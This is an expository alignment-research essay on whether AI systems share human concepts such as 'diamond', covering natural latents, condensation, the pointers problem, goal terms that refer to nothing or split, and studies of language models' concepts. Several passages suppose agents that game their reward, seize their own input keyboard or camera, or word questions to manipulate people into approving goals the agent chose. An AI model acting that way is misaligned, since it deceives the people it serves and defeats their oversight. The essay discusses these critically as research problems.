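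The size of C matters in practice. With C = 96, a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.01 bits guarantees a deterministic one with a total error of at most 0.96 bits, which is too loose a bound to be useful for a yes-or-no variable. If the true constant is close to 2, as numerical searches suggest, the bound is 0.02 bits. Another commenter used GPT-5.6 to extend the result to any number of observables. Lorell's thread also contains a counterexample, written by Claude Opus 5, to a stronger version that requires the deterministic latent to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one.

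### What this gives for "diamond"

Let X₁ and X₂ be close inspections of the two halves of a stone. Either half shows whether the stone is diamond, so redundancy holds. Mediation fails because the halves also share a colour, a temperature and a crystal orientation, and knowing that both are diamond doesn't account for those. "Diamond" is therefore not a natural latent here. At best it is one part of a natural latent that includes everything the halves share.

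The main theorem requires only that Alice's variable be redundant. If Bob's latent variable accounts for everything the halves have in common, it determines whether the stone is diamond. An AI that models stones closely enough to account for what the halves share therefore has that information somewhere in its model. The theorem gives no such guarantee for the sealed box from the discussion of de Blanc's method, because nothing either agent observes reveals what is inside.

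There are several reasons why this is less than a programmer needs.

The theorem guarantees that a function exists but doesn't identify it. Hardness, transparency and being made of carbon are also redundant across the halves, so Bob's model contains all of them in the same sense. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents, over which parts of the world.

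The bound is also an average over the situations the agents expect. Suppose one stone in a million is a fake that Alice can recognise from either half but Bob's variable can't distinguish from diamond. This adds only about 0.00002 bits to the error, but an agent that maximizes the number of "diamonds" could fill warehouses with that fake.

Both agents must divide the observations in the same way. Regrouping the four bits of the first example, with both copies of S in one observable and A and B in the other, makes the two observables independent without changing the world. The only natural latent is then a constant. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture observables far apart in space or time, and people and machines might well divide those in the same way. Demski (2026), in *Condensation and relevance*, describes the hope that agents who agree on some objective observables, such as the readings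 of scientific instruments, will also share many abstract concepts.

Finally, the agents have to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, but people build advanced AI partly to predict better than they do. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth, 2024) shows that nearly equal predictions are not enough. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are strings of a million bits each. Alice is almost certain that the strings are unrelated, but gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to their being identical. Bob's probabilities are the reverse. The divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits, which is tiny for strings of this length. Alice has a natural latent that is a constant, because she expects no correlation between the strings that would need explaining. Bob has one that is the entire string. The two latents share no information, even though each is natural to within a billionth of a bit for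 the agent who uses it.

It is hard to say how much this matters. In my example, Alice and Bob would agree about whether the strings were related as soon as they looked at them.

 

A comment under Wentworth's post questions whether two agents trained on somewhat different data would ever differ in this way. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) partly repairs the problem by proving that if a variable stays natural over a mixture of several distributions when their weights change, it is natural over each distribution. The theorem was motivated by the question of what makes the redness of a marker the same thing as the redness of a car, and one could ask the same about two diamonds.

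### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The theorems describe what follows if a concept is a natural latent. The natural abstraction hypothesis is a bolder claim about the world. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth describes abstraction as summarizing the information in one part of the world that is relevant far away. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are such summaries, and that a wide range of minds converge on approximately the same ones. Wentworth and Lorell cite similarities between trained neural networks. They also point out that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so babies must have picked out the likely referents before hearing it.

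*Abstractions are not Natural* argues against the hypothesis. One reason to doubt it is that an agent's concepts may depend on its senses and goals as well as its surroundings. A commenter on *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) mentions studies in which people tended to sort objects by shape, whereas dogs relied more on size and texture.

*A Test Suite for Concepts* criticizes work on natural latents for reusing a few examples, such as gases, dogs and biased coins, and for connecting them too loosely to the mathematics. It proposes testing the theory on a list of concepts, from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness. Neither the post nor its comments calculate any errors, but we can see roughly where the conditions would hold.

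A commenter suspects that "chair" is not a natural concept at all. Stools, rocking chairs and airplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them. If the observables are parts of the object, the concept is not redundant, because a wooden leg might equally belong to a table. If the observables are instead two weeks of video from a room with the object in it, either week shows whether people sit on it. "Something people sit on" is then redundant, and an AI that accounts for what the weeks have in common must contain that concept. The concept therefore seems more natural when the observables are human behaviour than when they are parts of furniture.

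Monogamy is harder, since a single day in a couple's life shows very little about whether they are monogamous. Longer periods would show more, though a secret affair might leave no trace in them. The custom of monogamy is probably easier than one couple's monogamy, because each half of a large population would show whether the custom exists.

The commenter who proposed honesty had a different worry, that a superintelligent AI might think of people the way we think of ants. An ant trap deceives ants into carrying poison home, but we wouldn't usually call the person who set it dishonest, perhaps because we don't think of ants as partners in communication. Another commenter contrasted an ambush in war with a false white flag, which abuses a signal that both sides want to keep. A third argued that disapproval is part of what "dishonest" means. An AI that predicted human conversation well could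 probably work out which acts people call dishonest, but the theorem wouldn't make it use that category for its own conduct.

### Condensation

A natural latent lumps together everything its observables share. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, instead allows many latent variables, each connected to its own group of observables. In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) explains the theory with the analogy of an information desk, where questions represent observables and notebooks represent latent variables. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with a question they ask. The notebooks should be organized so that the clerk fetches as little text as possible. Facts that help answer two questions should therefore go in one notebook with both tags, so that the clerk doesn't fetch them twice for a visitor who asks both.

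Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, works through a case with three words. A coin toss picks a topic, animals or tools, and each word is then one of two from that topic (cat or dog, hammer or saw). This makes four bits of information in total, one for the topic and one for each choice of word. The cost of looking up the first two words depends on where the topic is filed:

| Filing system | Bits fetched for words 1 and 2 |
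|---|---|
| Each complete word in its own notebook | 4 |
| Topic in one notebook tagged with all three words | 3 |
| Topic in a notebook tagged with words 2 and 3 only | 4 |

The first two words contain three bits between them, so three is the minimum. The middle system reaches the minimum for every combination of words, which Eisenstat calls perfect condensation. He proved that any two perfect condensations of the same observables agree in the following sense. For any group of observables, the variables in one system whose tags include the whole group together determine the corresponding variables in the other, and vice versa. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result.

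Condensation can partly separate the properties that the two halves of a stone share if we add a third observable, the table on which the stone is lying. The table has the same temperature as the stone but is made of a different material, so temperature goes in a notebook tagged with all three observables, and material goes in one tagged only with the halves. Crystal orientation has the same tags as material, so the two would still be in the same notebook. Separating them would take another observable that shared one but not the other. The concepts that condensation produces therefore depend on the choice of observables.

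Perfect condensation is not always possible, even approximately. Suppose there are three bits, and the third is 1 exactly when the other two differ. Knowing one bit doesn't help you predict either of the others, so there is nothing useful to put in a shared notebook. But storing each bit in its own notebook takes three bits, when two would be enough to determine the third. Demski also points out that the theory ignores the computation needed to get an answer from the notebooks, and that its rule for fetching them is somewhat artificial.

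In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat looks at systems that fall short of perfection. In one example, there are many dice with unknown biases, and each observation is the sum of rolling two of them. If each die contributes to enough observations, and no two dice contribute to nearly the same ones, two good models of the data should have variables that match one to one. He calls the example a bit artificial and would like better ones.

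Matching can also be looser than this. For example, suppose a point moves one step up or down every second, and the observables are its positions over an hour. One model might use the position at 30 minutes as its top variable, then the positions at 15 and 45 minutes, and so on. Another might start at 25 minutes and divide the hour differently from there. Both models satisfy their own version of mediation exactly, but their variables are about different moments. Eisenstat expects that a few variables in one model will nearly determine each variable in the other. If "diamond" behaves like this, a programmer who looked for a single matching variable would fail, but a few together might be enough.

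Kirchner calculated condensation scores for features taken from small language models, including GPT-2. On artificial data with known concepts, the best method got 86% of the way to the ideal score. But he did not test whether two representations with good scores contain the same concepts, which is what the agreement theorem is about.

### Guarantees that depend on the data or the training

Other researchers get guarantees by assuming more about where the data come from. Zheng et al. (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, prove that a learner can identify hidden concepts if the classes of examples it sees are diverse enough. When the classes are not diverse enough overall, the learner can still identify some of the concepts by comparing some of the classes.

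*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) has a theorem about language models. It assumes that hidden concepts generate both the text so far, x, and the next piece of text. If the possible continuations are varied enough, and x nearly determines the concepts, then the model's internal vector f(x) is approximately

f(x) ≈ A ℓ(x) + b,

where ℓ(x) lists the log-probabilities of the concepts' values given x, A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. The log-probability of "diamond" would then be one ingredient of a weighted sum. The requirement that x nearly determine the concepts resembles redundancy, and it excludes the sealed box for the same reason. The theorem also doesn't supply A, which a programmer would need in order to separate the ingredients.

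Ziyin and Chuang instead derive agreement from the training process in deep linear networks, which are simplified networks whose layers only multiply and add. Two such networks with different widths and depths, trained on different data with stochastic gradient descent, end up with the same representation in every pair of layers, up to a rotation. Most solutions that fit the data equally well lack this property, so fitting the data does not by itself produce the agreement. The proof suggests at least six ways the agreement could fail. Even where it holds, someone would still have to find which direction in either network represents diamond.

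## Goal terms that divide into several candidates or refer to nothing

The theories of natural latents and condensation deal with concepts that match something in the observations. But people also state goals in words that match nothing or match several things. A woman may want her grandmother's ghost to be happy, though there are no ghosts, and a collector may want jade, which turned out to be two minerals.

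### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth starts from the fact that people care about the true values of latent variables. If a friend disappeared ten years ago, you would want him to be living happily somewhere, even though you may never find out. An AI that merely convinced you he was well would change only your estimate of his well-being.

An AI that learns from people's judgements can easily end up trying to improve their estimates of the world rather than the world itself. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She ranks worlds with pictures of mass graves low. Most such pictures come from news reports, so the AI concludes that she wants mass killings to go unreported. It could ask her to rank its actions instead, but she can't foresee everything an action will lead to, and some actions may not fit into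 her model of the world at all, just as genetic engineering had no place in a medieval farmer's. Watching her behaviour won't settle what she values either, because her choices don't reveal how much she cares about people she can't affect.

So the AI has to aim at the latent variables themselves. But these belong to the person's model, and the world may contain nothing that corresponds to them. The pointers problem is to say what "correspond" means and which functions of which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in someone's model, if any do. In 2020 Wentworth considered this the main conceptual barrier to alignment.

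The AI then faces a dilemma. Let X stand for the latent variables in the person's model and U(X) for her utility. By her own lights, the best action a is the one that maximizes

E_H[U(X) | a],

where the subscript H means that her model supplies the probabilities. An AI that calculates this quantity inherits her mistakes. Many Londoners in 1850 blamed cholera on foul air, and an AI that planned with their model would have perfumed the streets and left the germs in the water. If the AI uses its own, better model, it has to maximize E_AI[U(X) | a]. But if its model doesn't contain X, this expression has no value.

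The cholera case is easy to resolve because people wanted clean air mainly as a means to health, and health appears in both models. That solution isn't available when people value the missing variable for its own sake.

### Terms with no referent

Wentworth's example of a variable that refers to nothing is the happiness of ghosts. An AI could seemingly ignore this variable and pursue the person's other goals, since no ghosts are unhappy if none exist. Demski describes a harder case, in which almost everyone in a community tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors and gives this as the reason for being honest, working hard and not murdering relatives. If the AI deletes the ghosts from these people's goals, it also deletes their stated reasons for the rest. The entry *ontological crisis* on the forum LessWrong gives a similar example from real life. A believer who loses faith in God may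 find that many of her goals no longer make sense, and has to rebuild her preferences.

When a goal term refers to nothing, the loss may be smaller than people's stated reasons suggest, since someone who stops believing in ghosts will usually go on protecting her family. But it can be hard to tell what she still wants. A woman who lights incense for her grandmother's ghost may also do it because her neighbours do, or because she likes the smell. An AI might reasonably help with either, but she mentions only the ghost when she explains why she does it.

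She may also have detailed beliefs about the ghost. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* describes a "squirgle", a computer-generated object that exists only on a television. A viewer can still recognise the squirgle later, predict that a shiny spot on it will stay where it is, and discover a scratch. Similarly, an AI could learn precisely what would annoy the grandmother's ghost, but that wouldn't determine whether the AI should try to please someone who doesn't exist.

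Someone also has to decide whether a term is empty. A commenter under *A Test Suite for Concepts* suggested adding divinities to its list of test concepts, because people know they disagree about whether divinities exist. An AI that removed God from a believer's goals would be taking a side in that disagreement. An AI that kept an empty term as its only goal could also do harm, because, like AIXI-atomic, it would act for the sake of the few unlikely worlds in which the term refers to something.

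### Terms with several candidates

Many discoveries leave a goal as it was. The Sun still appears to rise each morning, although astronomers now explain this by the Earth's rotation. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* similarly proposes, as a default, that learning what things are made of should not change what we care about. By this principle, an agent that discovers atomic nuclei should rebind its goal and keep making diamonds.

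The principle doesn't determine whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has eight neutrons instead of the usual six. It also decays into nitrogen, so a diamond made of it would lose half its carbon in 5,730 years. Yudkowsky's definition includes carbon-14 because he knew about isotopes and chose to ignore the number of neutrons. A definition written in 1900 would not have settled the matter, because nobody knew then that isotopes existed.

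Jade is a similar case. In 1863 the French mineralogist Alexis Damour showed that people had been using the name for two minerals, nephrite (a silicate of calcium and magnesium) and jadeite (a silicate of sodium and aluminium). Both are still called jade. Jewellers once used "ruby" for red spinel as well as red corundum, and the Black Prince's Ruby in the British crown is a spinel. But after mineralogists learned to tell the stones apart, only red corundum kept the name. The chemical differences alone did not determine that "jade" would keep its broad meaning and "ruby" would narrow.

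In 1973, the philosopher Hartry Field proposed a way to describe what a word refers to before anyone has chosen between its candidate referents. His example is Newton's word "mass", which has two successors in relativity. Rest mass doesn't depend on speed, while relativistic mass increases with it. The two differ by only 0.5% at a tenth of the speed of light, but at nine tenths relativistic mass is 2.3 times rest mass. Field said that Newton's word partially denoted both. On his account, a sentence containing the word is true if it is true of both quantities, false if it is false of both, and otherwise neither true nor false.

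This helps with goals as well as sentences. A plan that produces more nephrite and more jadeite clearly satisfies a request for more jade, but the request doesn't settle whether to swap one for the other. Field's method needs at least one candidate, so it doesn't help with a term like "ghost" that refers to nothing.

When a theory changes, some concepts carry over and others split. In the interview *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (Filan, 2022), the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong notes that energy before relativity is clearly continuous with energy after it. The old concept of temperature has at least two successors, a quantity in physics and how hot or cold a person feels. These differ for someone with a fever, so an AI that controls the heating would have to choose which one to regulate.

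### Cases a term was never used for

A word can also work well for every case people have met and still leave a new one unsettled. Arbital's example is whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of how much we should care about chimpanzees. They show empathy and can reason about means and ends, but they have smaller frontal cortices than humans and no recursive language, the kind that can place one sentence inside another. Even if scientists knew all such facts, someone who redefined "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities would have to decide which of these to require, and that decision would determine whether chimpanzees count. According to Arbital, a diamond maximizer faces the same kind of decision about carbon-14.

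Armstrong's *Reward splintering for AI design* shows why this is a value judgement as well as a matter of classification. It argues that "happiness" is a label for features that usually occur together, including a sense of well-being, genuine smiles, certain brain chemicals and a tendency to say "I am happy". People also assume that a happy being is biological and has a continuous identity. These features can occur separately. Someone with frozen facial muscles can be happy without smiling, and a simple program can print "I am happy" forever, presumably without feeling anything. People with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories, are a harder case.

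A psychologist might exclude people with amnesia from a definition of happiness because the narrower concept gave better predictions. That would change only how she describes them. If an AI's goal is to increase happiness, the same change would leave it free to sacrifice these people's happiness for its other goals.

How useful a concept is for prediction also depends on the subject being studied. Armstrong points out that nationality matters more than eye colour for understanding history, and less for understanding genetics. A theory of natural concepts can therefore supply good candidates for what "happiness" or "person" refers to, but it can't determine which of them people ought to care about.

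### Detecting that a term has failed

Wentworth thinks a general method for matching concepts between models probably exists, as long as the method can return an error when there is no match. He expects few errors if the natural abstraction hypothesis is right. The term "ghosts" should produce an error, which would show that there is nothing to translate and keep the AI from settling for the nearest match, such as the family's belief that the ghosts are happy. He accepts that there is no obviously correct way to proceed after an error.

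Carbon-14 is more dangerous for this approach because it might not produce an error. A 1900 chemist's variable for carbon matches "nuclei with six protons" almost perfectly and "nuclei with six protons and six neutrons" nearly as well. A search for the best match could return either one without warning that the other was a close second.

Armstrong's approach aims to detect such cases. He uses "model splintering" to mean that the features used to define a goal no longer occur together, and "concept extrapolation" to mean extending the goal to the new situation. The agent looks for reward functions on its new model that agree with the old reward function wherever the old one applied. If several simple ones do so but disagree with each other elsewhere, the reward has splintered.

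For carbon, suppose the old reward was one point per carbon atom. The new model records the number of protons, p, and of neutrons, n. Consider the reward

R = α [p = 6] + (1 − α) [p = 6 and n = 6],

where each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. An atom of ordinary carbon gets one point whatever the value of α, and an atom of any other element gets none. The old examples therefore can't determine α (leaving aside the 1% of natural carbon that has seven neutrons). But an atom of carbon-14 gets α points, so α is exactly what the agent needs to know.

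The restriction to simple reward functions matters because a function that counted every carbon atom except one particular atom would also fit the old examples closely. Armstrong has no precise definition of which candidates are natural enough to consider. He also warns against extending a goal in stages without comparing each new model with the original examples. An agent that first met carbon-14 before it could count neutrons would treat it as carbon, since it behaves like other carbon in chemical reactions. When the agent later learned to count neutrons, its latest version of the goal would already include carbon-14, so it would not notice that the original examples left open whether carbon-14 should count.

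In practice, an agent can ignore most possible splits. In the interview, Armstrong describes an image-recognition task in which each picture shows either two zeros or two ones, one above the other. The label could refer to the upper digit, the lower digit, or any of hundreds of individual curves. Even unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one show that the choice between upper and lower matters. Similarly, an agent that makes diamonds from mined graphite may never need to decide whether carbon-14 counts, because mined graphite contains almost none.

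Ghosts fit this scheme less well. The agent could look for things that accompanied the old goal, such as burning incense, keeping promises and feeling at peace about the dead, and treat each as a candidate. But these were signs that the ghosts were happy, or ways to make them happy. Extrapolation can turn them into goals, though the believer never said she valued any of them without the ghosts.

The unwanted candidates include the reward process itself. If an AI learns from videos of happy people, the hypothesis that it should produce such videos fits the training perfectly. Armstrong believes, but has not proved, that "make real people happy" would come next for an AI with a good model of the world, well ahead of hypotheses about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. Designers could then rule out the first hypothesis and use the second, which would make the problem much easier.

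### Caution and questions

An agent doesn't have to resolve an ambiguity if the same plan is best under every interpretation. Armstrong proposes a way to measure when this fails. Let wᵢ be the weight of candidate reward Rᵢ, which is higher if Rᵢ is simple and fits the examples, and let V(R) be the highest expected score that any plan can achieve on R. The measure is

Σ wᵢ V(Rᵢ) − V(Σ wᵢ Rᵢ).

The measure is zero if one plan is best for every candidate, and it grows with the reward lost by using a single plan for all of them. Suppose a workshop has 10 grams of ordinary carbon, 30 grams of carbon-14, and time to use only one of them. A broad reward counts grams of diamond made from either, a narrow reward counts only ordinary diamond, and the two have equal weight. The best scores are 30 on the broad reward and 10 on the narrow one, an average of 20. On the averaged reward, using the ordinary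 carbon scores 10 and using the carbon-14 scores 15, so the measure is 20 − 15 = 5. If the workshop had only 8 grams of carbon-14, ordinary carbon would be best on both rewards and the measure would be zero.

When the measure is high, the agent can be cautious or ask. A cautious agent might judge each plan by its lowest score on any candidate. It would choose the ordinary carbon, which scores at least 10, over the carbon-14, which might score zero. An agent that maximized the average score would choose the carbon-14.

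Judging each plan by its worst score works badly when the goal involves ghosts. Suppose one candidate is the literal happiness of ghosts, and every plan scores zero on it. If no plan scores below zero on the other candidates, every plan's worst score is zero, and the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. Armstrong suggests a smooth minimum, which lets the other scores count a little. With one common version, −ln(e⁻ˣ + e⁻ʸ), a plan with scores of 0 and 1 gets −0.31 and a plan with scores of 0 and 3 gets −0.05, so the agent prefers the second. The agent could also discard any candidate that its actions can't affect, but then it would have decided that the ghosts don't matter.

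The agent could instead ask people what they mean. For carbon-14 this may be enough, because the customer can say whether she wants a radioactive diamond. But the agent must first locate the person to ask in its model of the world. If its goal defines programmers as beings made of carbon atoms, and its new model contains only quantum fields, "programmer" must also be rebound to something in the new model. Arbital suggests that programmers may be easier to locate than most things, because an agent could look for whoever caused its own code to exist. Designers could also tell the agent to obey whatever is typed on a particular keyboard, but then it could type the answers itself, much like the agent that tapes a photograph over its camera.

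The wording of a question can also determine the answer. The agent could say that carbon-14 diamond has the same bonds as any other diamond, or that it is radioactive and will slowly turn into nitrogen. Both statements are true, but a customer might accept the stone after hearing the first and refuse it after hearing the second. An agent that can predict these reactions is close to choosing its own goal and getting a person to approve it.

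Armstrong proposes training the agent on examples of manipulative and honest questions. He expects this to help for a while, but a sufficiently capable agent could eventually get any answer by asking only questions that counted as honest. People would then have nothing left to teach it, and it would have to rely on its own judgement.

Someone who believes in ghosts may not know what she would want if there were none, and she may distrust her first reaction to learning that they don't exist. Richard Ngo suggested to Wentworth that an AGI would probably understand what people mean by their words, but even a perfect understanding of her words would not tell the AGI what she wants if she has no answer herself.

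### Revising concepts in ways people would endorse

Demski thinks a solution should take into account what the person wants done with her own concepts. People have long had to deal with valued things that turned out not to exist. An AI should learn how people revise their ideas, and especially which ways of doing so they approve of on reflection.

Like Kosoy, Demski wants the AI to adopt the person's prior (her starting beliefs) along with her utility function. If the AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and she does not trust this belief, its plans may be bad from her point of view even if it has her utility function exactly right. If she does trust the AI's model, an AI that starts from her prior will come to trust that model too, so using her prior loses nothing. The usual objection is that real human beliefs are too irrational to build into a powerful system. He replies that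 he means the prior people would endorse, which may be quite different from one extracted from their behaviour or brains.

His example is depression. People often treat it as a single hidden condition that causes various symptoms, but many psychologists think that the symptoms reinforce one another. With five symptoms, the first model has five links, one from the condition to each symptom, while the second can have up to ten, one between each pair of symptoms. An AI with the second model may have no single variable for depression. If its goal is to cure depression, it should not aim to convince people that depression is cured or go back to their cruder model.

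Demski wants the AI to use a model that, by people's own standards, tracks what they care about better than their own model does. We already defer to experts in this way. For example, a patient can believe that a good psychiatrist will judge how depressed she is more accurately than she can herself.

This approach gives a plausible answer for carbon-14. Scientists call carbon-12, carbon-13 and carbon-14 all carbon, so an AI that had learned how they use the word would probably count carbon-14 as carbon. It might also learn that people who ask for an engagement ring don't want a radioactive one. For ghosts, the AI should help the believer think through the loss, without treating her first reaction as final. But two thoughtful believers could reach different conclusions, and so could the same believer after different conversations. The phrase "what she would endorse on reflection" may therefore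 also have several candidate referents, or none.

Demski's later essay *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* considers what a strong learner should take from a model it knows to be wrong. Students benefit from learning that electrons circle the nucleus like planets, even though this is false. If an AI treats everything such a model implies as data, it may learn to copy the model's errors.

Demski suggests smaller updates, such as doubling the odds of a claim from 2:1 to 4:1, which raises its probability from 67% to 80%. Ten examples from the model that each doubled the odds would multiply them by 1,024, so he also limits the total update. For instance, if the first example multiplied the odds by the square root of 2, the second by the fourth root of 2, the third by the eighth root of 2, and so on, all the examples together could never more than double the odds.

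An AI could treat a community's talk of ghosts this way, as limited evidence that honesty and family matter, but no amount of such talk would persuade it that ghosts exist. Demski calls the formal details rushed and does not claim that the method improves generalization to unfamiliar situations. The method would therefore be of little help with carbon-14 or chimpanzees, which the old model does not include.

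## How closely language models' concepts match human ones

A language model learns the word "diamond" from human writing, so its concept of diamond might well be close to ours. To check for such a match, researchers have tested whether models use words as people do, whether they judge the same things to be similar, and whether separately trained networks represent things alike. The results are mixed, and a model could do well on all three tests without being able to tell a diamond from cubic zirconia.

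### Using words as people do

A model that has read "a car is a vehicle" thousands of times can repeat it without having much of a concept of vehicles. In *Investigating Concept Alignment Using Implausible Category Members*, Rane, Lake and Griffiths (2026) therefore asked questions that hardly anyone would write down, such as "Is an olive a vehicle?" They took objects from the examples of everyday categories listed in a classic study by the psychologists Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis, then asked models and people whether each object belonged to its own category and to several wrong ones.

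Models counted "words" as vehicles and as clothing, several vegetables as fruit, and various harmless objects as weapons. "Words" was on the list because Rosch and Mervis had included it as a marginal weapon. Few people would ever say that words are clothing, but the vegetables are weak evidence of a strange concept, because botanists also count tomatoes and pumpkins as fruit. People are inconsistent about borderline items too. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* describes a study that asked people questions such as "Is an olive a fruit?" twice, two weeks apart, and found that they changed their answers on such items up to 22% of the time.

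Rane and colleagues also show that these mistakes lead to bad behaviour in later tasks. Such mistakes matter most for a maximizer, like the agent that could fill warehouses with fake diamonds.

Another test is to ask for a definition, which works well for people. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why. The paper treats an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. People misinterpret concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for example, will get both the definition and the examples wrong. A short set of questions, which the paper calls a keystone, can therefore rule out every misunderstanding people actually have. A model might have misunderstandings no person has, in which case it could answer the keystone correctly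 and still misapply the concept. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk, likewise suggests that models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For the concepts they had defined correctly, the researchers gave them three further tasks:

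- to say whether an example fits the concept
- to write an example that meets certain constraints
- to edit an example so that it does or doesn't fit

The models got 27.5% of the classifications wrong, compared with 50% for random guessing, and failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. In a separate experiment, each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and then judged it in a new conversation. The table shows how often four of the models failed.

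| Model | Classifying | Writing | Editing | Judging its own example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% |

(The published rates for classifying and self-judgement are twice as high, because the researchers scaled them so that guessing scores 1.)

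DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, almost never contradicted itself, but it failed more than half of the editing tasks. A model that applies a word consistently but wrongly has a definite concept that differs from ours, and someone could try to translate it, whereas a model that contradicts itself three times in ten may have no single concept that the word refers to.

Mancoridis and colleagues did not include a human comparison group. They give examples of failures that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but plenty of people can define a Shakespearean sonnet and still write a bad one. They also had models invent new questions about a concept, answer them and grade the answers. The grades differed from the expected ones 31% of the time. They call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a model may also approve its own wrong answers. But an arithmetic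 slip would also count as a misunderstanding, so the figure could be too high.

All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger ones have since appeared. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) tested five later models, including GPT-5.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on demonstratives (words such as "this" and "that"). What "this diamond" refers to depends on where the speaker is, and a language model has no location. In both languages tested, the models' answers differed from people's on the vast majority of items, except for words for things close to the speaker. These differences were statistically significant but not necessarily large.

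*The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of various categories, such as an occupation. Across the 14 categories with full human data, the most common answer made up an average of 75% of the models' answers, compared with 34% of people's. Models and people had the same most common answer in only five of the 14. *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o moved between more closely related ideas than people did and covered a smaller range of meanings. Neither result shows that the models misuse words, since someone who always says "robin" when asked for a bird may still recognise every bird.

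### Finding the same things similar

Most people shown a diamond, a cubic zirconia and a lump of charcoal would probably pick the charcoal as the odd one out. Choices like this show which things people find similar without requiring definitions. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study in which Du and colleagues analysed 4.7 million such choices among 1,854 objects, made by people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0.

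For each group, the analysis gives every object a list of 66 numbers, none of them negative, chosen to predict that group's choices. The similarity s of two objects is found by multiplying their lists number by number and adding up the results. The probability that k is the odd one out among i, j and k is then

e^s(i,j) / (e^s(i,j) + e^s(i,k) + e^s(j,k)).

If s is 3 for diamond and zirconia and 1 for the other two pairs, charcoal is the odd one out 79% of the time. Many of the 66 numbers had an obvious meaning, such as how closely an object relates to animals or how fine its pattern is. The models' lists strongly resembled the human ones, and they also resembled activity in brain regions that respond to particular categories, such as faces and places.

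This agreement is impressive for models that are now several generations old, but it settles little about what a model's word "diamond" refers to. Diamond and charcoal are both mostly carbon, while zirconia contains none. A model that agrees with people that charcoal is the odd one out has shown that it groups clear, sparkling stones together, which it could do whether its word "diamond" referred to diamond or to anything that looks like one.

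The comparison also uses the models' answers rather than their internal states. A system trained to predict human writing could report which things people find similar without using those similarities when it plans.

Representational similarity analysis is a stricter comparison. Researchers list how different each pair of items is for people, make the same list for a model, and measure the correlation between the two lists. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) applied this to judgements about sentences, including some with sarcasm or recent slang. The models' judgements matched people's fairly well when compared directly, with GPT-4 the closest, but their patterns of similarity matched much less closely. For sarcasm and slang, the second of two studies found correlations between 0.55 and 0.75, lower than the correlations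 between people.

Larger models seem to match human concepts more closely. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared five models' ratings of words with people's. GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 all came closer to the human pattern than GPT-3.5 did. But size accounted for only about 16% of the variation in similarity, and with five models it is hard to separate the effects of size and newer training data.

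Abstract words are a harder test, and they matter more for goals such as happiness. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) collected the properties that people and models associate with abstract concepts. Three leading models gave many more verbal associations than people did, and far fewer feelings and inner states. Even when models mentioned a type of property about as often as people did overall, they often mentioned it for different concepts. The models came from different companies but resembled one another much more than they resembled people, so agreement between models is poor evidence that any of them shares a human concept.

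### Agreement between networks

Networks may still agree with one another because they have all learned something about the world. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become larger and more capable. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real objects. Pictures and text correspond to the shadows.

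A network represents each picture or piece of text as a vector, a long list of numbers. Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each pair, they found the pictures with vectors closest to the picture's and the captions with vectors closest to the caption's, then counted how many of these neighbours matched. More capable language models agreed better with vision models, and the best score was about 0.16 out of 1. With 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours each, that is about 1.6 matching neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between this score and 1 is noise or real disagreement. They also found that, among 78 vision models, those that performed best on a range of tasks were the most alike.

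They suggest three causes. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are better able to find the best representation, and networks tend to favour simple solutions. They also prove convergence for an idealized case. For some training methods, the best possible vectors f satisfy

f(a) · f(b) = ln [P(a | b) / P(a)] + c,

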